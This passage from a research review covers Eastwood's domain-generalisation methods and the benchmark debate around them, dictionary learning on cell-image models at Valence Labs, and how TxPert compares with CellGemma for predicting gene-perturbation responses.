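In their main image test, ColoredMNIST, a model must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every domain. Colour gives it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain, where the colours are reversed. Ordinary training, which pools the data from all domains and minimises the average error, scored 27.9%. Quantile training scored 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits, but only 53.4% without a period of ordinary training first.

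They also used photographs of animals from automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the loss, a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) and CORAL are established methods. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain, and CORAL makes the statistics of the features similar across domains.

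| Training method | Average | 0.75 quantile | 0.90 quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Quantile training did best in every column, and the higher α gave the better result on the worst camera. Its better average is surprising, since the method in principle gives up average performance. Eastwood and colleagues think the 48 test cameras may not be typical of the training cameras.

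α has its intended meaning only if the training domains are a random sample of the domains in which people will use the model. Eastwood and his co-authors suggest picking 100 American hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training with the desired α and then releasing the model to all the country's hospitals. As they admit, this would be expensive, and the guarantee would not extend to new kinds of hospital. But developers can at least try to satisfy the random-sampling assumption when they collect data, whereas few can check an assumption about which kinds of shift will occur.

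### Putting spurious features to use

A model that ignores colour on ColoredMNIST is safe but discards useful information. In the test domain, colour still predicts the label better than shape does, provided the model accounts for the reversed relationship between colour and label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how a model can detect this reversal without labels. Eastwood and Shashank Singh are joint first authors, with Nicolicioiu, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf as co-authors.

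Their definitions are exact. A feature is stable if the probability of each label, given the feature, is the same in every domain. If that probability changes between domains, the feature is unstable, or spurious. Shape is stable in this sense and colour is spurious. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, has five steps:

1. On the training domains, learn stable and spurious features, with one classifier for the stable features that all the domains share.
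2. In the new domain, use the stable classifier to give every unlabelled image a provisional label.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the provisional labels from the spurious features alone.
4. Correct this classifier for the mistakes in the provisional labels.
5. Combine its predictions with those of the stable classifier.

For step 4, let ε₀ and ε₁ be the fractions of provisional labels that are right when the true label is 0 and 1. The method can estimate both from the stable classifier's own probabilities, if those are accurate. If the new classifier gives a probability q that the provisional label is 1, the probability that the true label is 1 is

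(q + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

If the provisional labels are right 75% of the time in both classes, a green digit with q = 0.70 has a 0.90 chance of actually belonging to class 1. The colour classifier can therefore be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In theory, the labels only need to be slightly better than chance, but the method needs more images when they are less accurate.

Step 5 uses log-odds, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

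logit(P) = logit(p_S) + logit(p_U) − logit(π)

Here p_S is the stable prediction, p_U is the corrected spurious one, and π is the share of class 1 in the new domain. When π = 0.5, the last term is zero and the odds simply multiply. A stable prediction of 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3) and a spurious prediction of 0.8 (4 to 1) then give odds of about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of about 0.90. If 80% of cases belonged to class 1, a spurious prediction of 0.8 would add no information, and the formula would correctly return 0.7.

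Both formulas require the stable and spurious features to be independent given the label. Among digits of the same class, the colour must give no information about the shape. Otherwise the combination could count the same evidence twice. If the second feature were a copy of the first, two predictions of 0.8 would combine to 0.94 even though the second added no information. The correction in step 4 would also fail, because the provisional labels might be wrong more often for red digits than for green ones, and the colour classifier would learn those mistakes.

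*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes an example where no method could succeed without this condition. In the example, S and U are two fair coin tosses. In one world the label is 1 when both land heads, and in another it is 1 when S lands heads and U lands tails. The two worlds have the same unlabelled data and the same best prediction from S, but U has the opposite relationship to the label in each.

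On ColoredMNIST, the stable classifier alone scored 70.6%, and the full method scored 88.1%. A model trained on labelled data from the test domain scored 89.9%. Part of the gain came from repeating the relabelling several times, which the theory does not cover. On artificial data built to violate the independence condition, the method still scored 88.6%, against 69.6% for IRM, for reasons not fully understood. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method did better than ordinary training on all four styles, by 6.4 points on sketches and 1.1 to 2.8 on the others. Another method, ACTIR, beat it on paintings.

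### The dispute over benchmarks

These gains depend on what the methods are compared with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experiments had made specialised methods look better than they were. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings, and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the best specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Eastwood's work is open to that criticism because the ColoredMNIST experiments for Stable Feature Boosting used labelled test-domain data to choose settings. The Stable Feature Boosting paper calls this "far from ideal" and says it is hard to avoid on that dataset.

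On five DomainBed datasets, quantile training averaged 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for CORAL. This is close to what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would have predicted. Eastwood and colleagues replied that averages are the wrong test. They argued that these algorithms have benefits that are "invisible through the lens of average performance", and that a benchmark should report the whole distribution of errors over many test domains. DomainBed's datasets have too few domains for that, with only four or six each.

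The camera results partly support the reply. IRM has a worse average than ordinary training but a lower loss at the 0.75 and 0.90 quantiles, which an average would have hidden. On the worst camera, however, IRM does much worse. The clearest support comes from a dataset of molecules with 43,793 test domains, where quantile training with α = 0.99 reduced the worst loss from ordinary training's 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the average only from 0.051 to 0.053. But the domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst one may be just a few odd molecules, and the loss at the 0.99 quantile barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.46. Ordinary training is the only reliable comparison on this dataset, because the quantiles printed for IRM and another method are identical to those for the cameras, probably because of a copying error.

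A year later, Eastwood's own experiments partly supported Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. On the Camelyon17 hospital images, ordinary training and IRM both scored 90.2% and Stable Feature Boosting scored 90.3%. A lower learning rate and shorter training had raised the first two scores from about 70%, a much larger gain than the new method's 0.1 points. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* concedes that well-tuned ordinary training is hard to beat on real data, especially when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and the shift is mild. Stable Feature Boosting can help only where relying on stable features helps.

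This pre-training on ImageNet is itself a weakness of the benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pre-trained networks, which may already carry information about the supposedly unseen test domain. It also criticises the reliance on a single test domain, a criticism similar to Eastwood's.

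### Domain generalisation in 2025 and 2026

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training "a persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) still names two specialised methods, SWAD and MIRO, as setting the standard on that benchmark, so researchers don't agree on which methods perform best.

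The theoretical objection to averaging errors across domains also remains valid. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a predictor that has an error of 0.3 in every domain with one that makes no errors in half the domains and has an error of 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But on a yes-or-no task, an error of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so that predictor is useless in half the domains.

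The largest recent comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training. Some gains were larger, such as in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. But no method was reliably good, and one that led on kitchen videos with sound came last on the motors. Even the best method on the motors fell well short of the 99.9% scored by a model trained on the target conditions.

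Very large training sets have not closed the gap either, although they can appear to. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than older models do. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found at least 16 million such pictures among about 200 million images of the kind used to train it. When they trained CLIP on 57 million ordinary photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings, which indicates that much of its apparent ability to handle new domains came from having seen them in training.

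*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* recommends giving the model information about its current domain so that it can adapt its predictions. Stable Feature Boosting also adapts its predictions to the domain, but it gets the information from unlabelled images. When a feature's meaning changes between two hospitals, no single fixed predictor can make the best use of it in both.

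## Models of cells at Valence Labs

At Valence Labs, Eastwood moved from leading papers to contributing to team projects. He is the sixth of seven authors on a paper about interpreting the internals of a model of cell images, and the fifth of fifteen on TxPert, a model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations. Middle authors usually have a supporting role, so both papers are better credited to the lab than to him. Still, the problems resemble those in his earlier research. The first paper is about finding meaningful parts in a representation, and the second is about making predictions that hold up under new conditions.

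### Looking for concepts in cell images

Recursion's robots perturb cells and then photograph them. When a model trained on the photographs represents two perturbations similarly, biologists can tell that the perturbations have similar effects, but not what those effects have in common. They would want to know, for example, whether the cells had shrunk or lost contact with their neighbours.

Researchers who study language models have a method for this kind of question. They suspect that a network stores more concepts than its representation has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions. It writes each representation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

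x ≈ z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_M W_M

where the W's are the directions and all but a few of the weights z are zero. Each weight is called a feature. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns the directions and the weights together. In the TopK version, the network computes all M weights at once, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero.

Most of the method's successes involve models trained on text or on pictures with captions, so the concepts it finds may be readable only because people had already put them into words. In a paper at the 2025 ICML conference, Donhauser and colleagues tested whether the method also works on models trained without text. They used two masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The larger one has 1.9 billion parameters and turns each crop of a cell photograph into 1,664 numbers.

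### How the algorithm works

They replaced the sparse autoencoder with an algorithm of their own, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL). It has four steps:

1. From a dictionary of 8,192 directions, pick the five that best match the representation.
2. Find the weights on those five that reproduce the representation most closely.
3. Subtract the result, and repeat the first two steps on what is left. After 20 rounds, the representation is a sum of at most 100 directions.
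4. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the remaining error, then start again with new images.

The subtraction matters because directions overlap. For example, the representation (5, 1) has a match of 5 with the direction a = (1, 0), 1 with b = (0, 1) and about 4.3 with c = (0.71, 0.71). Picking the best two at once gives a and c, although c scores well mainly because it resembles a. Picking a first and subtracting 5a leaves (0, 1), which b matches best.

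Before running ICFL, the team uses untreated cells to rescale the representations, a step called whitening. Untreated cells differ a lot from one another, for instance because they are at different stages of division. An algorithm that minimises its total error will therefore use most of its directions to represent these differences. Whitening stretches and shrinks the space until untreated cells vary equally in every direction. Suppose they vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.5 in another, and that switching off a gene moves cells by 5 units in the first and 2 in the second. After whitening, the shifts are 0.5 and 4, so the second shift, which is unusual for an untreated cell, is now the larger.

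A common problem in dictionary learning is dead features, which the model almost never uses. The table shows how many of the 8,192 features were dead at the end of training:

| Method | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| ICFL | 55 | 341 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 7,640 | 8,026 |

ICFL clearly did better than the sparse autoencoder, but the autoencoder was a weak baseline. Its training was unstable, and with whitening it regularly used only 166 features. ICFL's features were also more specific to particular cell types and perturbations, though the autoencoder's poor training may explain some of that advantage. The two methods preserved about the same amount of biological information when they reconstructed the representation from its features. Whitening made a clear difference on that measure, so it may be the more important of the paper's two ideas.

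### What the features capture

Donhauser and colleagues measured that information with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a representation to test what it contains. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the larger model's representation before any dictionary learning. Accuracy is averaged over the classes, so random guessing would score one divided by the number of classes.

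| What the probe had to identify | Classes | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| Experiment the image came from | 272 | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 0.1% |
| Gene cut with CRISPR (strong effects only) | 5 | 94.6% | 20% |
| Functional group of the gene cut | 39 | 32.1% | 2.6% |

The second row shows that the model encodes slight differences in conditions between experiments. In the terms of Eastwood's earlier work, these differences are a source of spurious features. If certain genes appeared mostly in certain experiments, a probe could use the differences to predict the gene. To prevent this, the team trained the other probes on some experiments and tested them on others.

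When they repeated the probes on representations rebuilt from ICFL's features, accuracy barely fell for cell type, experiment and the five strong gene cuts, but it fell noticeably on the two harder tasks. The harder tasks matter most for discovering something new, since people can already tell a liver cell from a blood vessel cell without a neural network.

The team also compared the features with 964 that experts had designed by hand for CellProfiler, a widely used program for analysing microscope images. They scored each feature's selectivity, which is how often it is active for one perturbation minus how often it is active for the others. A feature that is active in 60% of images of one perturbation and 10% of the rest scores 0.5. For a fair comparison, they let about 100 features of each kind be active per image. ICFL's best features nearly matched the hand-made ones, and the two sets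 tended to do well on the same perturbations, with a correlation of 0.71. But the hand-made features did best with about 300 active per image, and it is an open question whether learned features can match that peak.

The most concrete result concerns adherens junctions, the proteins that hold neighbouring cells together. One feature was active mainly when a gene for these junctions had been cut, and the images that matched it best showed small, bright, isolated cells. CRISPR does not work on every cell, so some cells in these images look normal. The team made heat maps showing where the feature's direction appeared in each image, and an expert separately labelled 124 cells in five images as affected or unaffected. The heat maps were bright on all 93 affected cells and dark on 27 of the 31 unaffected ones, although the model had been given no labels for single cells. The sample was small,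 though, with five images chosen from those that best matched the feature, and the team picked adherens junctions because they are easy to see by eye.

Other features were harder to interpret. For some perturbations, the heat maps highlighted the empty space between cells. The team suggests that these features respond to a lack of cells, which is plausible if the perturbations stop cells from multiplying.

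Donhauser and colleagues call their features "clearly incomplete" because the probes do much worse on subtle changes. They don't know whether better dictionary learning or a larger image model would fix this, or whether the image model stores subtle changes in a form that no set of directions can capture.

### Dictionary learning and disentanglement

The paper cites Eastwood and Williams's 2018 framework as part of disentanglement, a neighbouring tradition that shares dictionary learning's aim of finding the concepts behind the data, and describes two differences. The goal of disentanglement is a short list of numbers, ideally one for each factor of variation, while the list in dictionary learning is much longer than the representation itself, with only a few entries active at a time. Dictionary learning is also applied to a model that someone has already trained for another purpose, rather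 than used to build a model that is readable from the start, as disentanglement is meant to do.

The second difference explains much of the method's appeal to a company like Recursion, which already has large image models and would rather interpret them than train new ones. However, unlike Eastwood's method based on data augmentation, ICFL has no proof that it can recover the true factors. It does use some extra information, since the untreated cells indicate which variation to ignore.

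The team has only indirect evidence that the image model itself uses these directions. The model passes only part of its internal representation to the component that draws the picture, and the information about perturbations is just as easy to read from the part it doesn't pass on. They take this as a sign that the model uses the information in its own processing. A more direct test would be to change a feature and observe the effect. Mueller, Lee and colleagues did this in language models and found that the features gave imprecise control. That result weakens the case for using such features to steer a model, but it matters less for biologists who only want a description of what a gene does to a cell.

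### TxPert

Unlike models that interpret images, TxPert predicts how active every other measured gene will be after a given gene is perturbed in a given cell type. Wenkel, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *TxPert*. Valence Labs' announcement of 22 May, also titled *TxPert* (2025), came with code and a web tool for trying the model. The paper still appears to be a preprint, though Tu also presents the model in a University of British Columbia thesis, *Graph-augmented deep learning*.

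The practical motive for modeling cells is that there are more possible experiments than any laboratory can run. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form nearly 200 million pairs, and each pair might act differently across hundreds of cell types.

The model has three parts. One turns the gene activity of an untreated cell into a list of numbers s. A second turns the perturbed gene p into a list z_p of the same length. A third, the decoder g, turns their sum into the predicted activity:

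ŷ = g(s + z_p)

For two perturbed genes, the model adds both lists to s. A useful z_p is harder to find for a gene that nobody perturbed in the training data. TxPert gets it from a graph in which each gene is a point and lines join genes known to be related. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each gene's list using the lists of its neighbours, so the list for an unperturbed gene comes to reflect genes that were perturbed. If the new gene helps to build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, its neighbours probably do too, and the model can predict a similar response.

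Two of the four graphs, STRING and Gene Ontology, are public collections of biological knowledge. The other two come from Recursion's own experiments, one of them from microscope images of perturbed cells. Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* reports that the model has 8 million parameters, which is small by the standards of 2025. The lab argues in the paper that data on perturbed cells are plentiful but too repetitive for a large model to learn the biology from scratch.

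Wenkel and colleagues checked that the predictions depended on the graph by rewiring STRING's lines at random. The predictions got steadily worse as more lines were rewired. Deleting lines did surprisingly little harm until more than 60% were gone, probably because information can still reach a gene by a longer route. Using all four graphs gave the best results, so outside researchers who have only the public graphs can't fully reproduce those results.

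### The three tests

TxPert's main score is the Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and the observed changes in gene activity. The team measured each change against untreated cells from the same experimental batch, because batches differ even when nobody perturbs anything. They tested three kinds of new condition, each against a simple baseline that involves no learning:

| New condition | Data | Baseline | TxPert against the baseline |
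|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen gene, known cell line | Four human cell lines | Average effect of all the training perturbations | Better in all four |
| Unseen pair, each gene seen alone | Gene pairs in K562 leukaemia cells | Sum of the two separate effects | Better |
| Known gene, unseen cell line | Each of the four lines held out in turn | The gene's average effect in the other lines | Better in all four |

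TxPert also beat two earlier models, GEARS and scLAMBDA, wherever the team compared them. On unseen genes, GEARS did worse than simply predicting the average response to perturbations. That average is roughly right most of the time because many perturbations stress the cell, and a stressed cell stops dividing and starts recycling its own parts, whichever gene was perturbed. However, the average is useless for choosing between two genes.

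Wenkel and colleagues also used a retrieval score to test whether a model can distinguish between genes. The score measures how often the model's prediction for a gene is closer to that gene's true effect than to another gene's. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that predicts the same effect for every gene scores about 0.5, however accurate that prediction is on average.

They also compared TxPert with the experiments themselves. They split the cells given the same perturbation into two halves, averaged each half and measured how well the averages agreed. On unseen genes, TxPert's correlation was competitive with this agreement in two of the four cell lines and close to it in a third. Valence Labs concludes that the model is "effectively predicting cellular outcomes as well as conducting real-world lab experiments".

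That is too strong. Each half contains only half the cells, so both averages are noisier than the full average that the team scores TxPert against. If the halves correlate at 0.6 and their noise is independent, a perfect prediction of the true effect would correlate with the full average at about 0.87. A model that scored 0.6 would match the correlation between the halves but still be far from perfect. The paper itself says that the correlation between the halves isn't an upper limit. The gap between TxPert and the experiments was also much larger on the retrieval score, so the model is better at predicting the general shape of a response than what distinguishes one gene from another.

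The version that worked best on unseen cell lines, by a wide margin, has no encoder for the untreated cell. It computes a change from the perturbed gene alone and adds it to the cell's starting activity, so it predicts the same change in a liver cell as in a white blood cell. It can still beat the baseline by estimating a gene's typical effect more accurately, but it can't predict that a gene will matter in one tissue and not in another, which is often what a drug developer needs to know. The team blames the small number of cell lines in the training data, and lists tests of these context-specific effects as a next step.

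They also report that when an experiment turns down a gene whose perturbation was not in TxPert's training data, the model usually fails to predict that the gene's own activity will fall. A person would get this right without any data. The architecture gives the model no way to learn this effect for an unseen gene, and many other methods avoid the problem by filling in the correct value.

### Simple averages and CellGemma

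TxPert came out soon after several independent studies found that prominent models of its kind did no better than averages or simple linear methods. In a public competition later that year, almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, the average size of their mistakes, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The rules did not penalise entrants for falling below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

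*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It introduces CellGemma, a Google DeepMind model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles, and tests it against eight others, including TxPert, in 32 settings. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response of the cell population and 31% for the best published model with broad coverage.

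The table shows Pearson delta scores for five of the settings closest to TxPert's own tests. Scores are matched to models by their order in the report's chart.

| Setting | CellGemma | TxPert | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen gene, HepG2 (liver) | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Unseen gene, Jurkat (T cells) | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Unseen gene, K562 (leukaemia) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Unseen gene, RPE1 (retina) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
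| Pair of genes, each seen alone | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

On this reading, TxPert did worse than the average on all eight tests of genetic perturbations, the task for which Valence Labs built it. Oddly, it beat the average on half of the 14 drug tests. Wenkel and colleagues, however, had reported that TxPert beat the average for unseen genes in the same four cell lines. The two teams may have divided the data differently or measured different genes, and Google's researchers may not have had access to Recursion's private graphs. According to *CellGemma* (Park, 2026), they retrained the competing models under common conditions, which is fairer in one way but can leave a model with settings that don't suit it. Each team also found that its own model was the best. TxPert's advantage over a simple average is in doubt until independent researchers run the comparison.

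The blogger ekernf01 had predicted this kind of confusion in *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, which described the field as too young for a stable consensus on performance.

CellGemma receives the average response as part of its input and predicts only how a particular cell will depart from it (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). This gives it an advantage because it doesn't have to relearn the general stress response, which is what the other models mostly seem to learn. Whitening in the dictionary-learning paper is similar, since it also removes the variation that cells have in common so that the model can learn from the rest.

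Wang and colleagues also tested their predictions in the laboratory, whereas the TxPert team used existing datasets. Wang's team used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. Some of the selected compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells. The benefit varied between cell lines, and Park reports almost none in one of the three.
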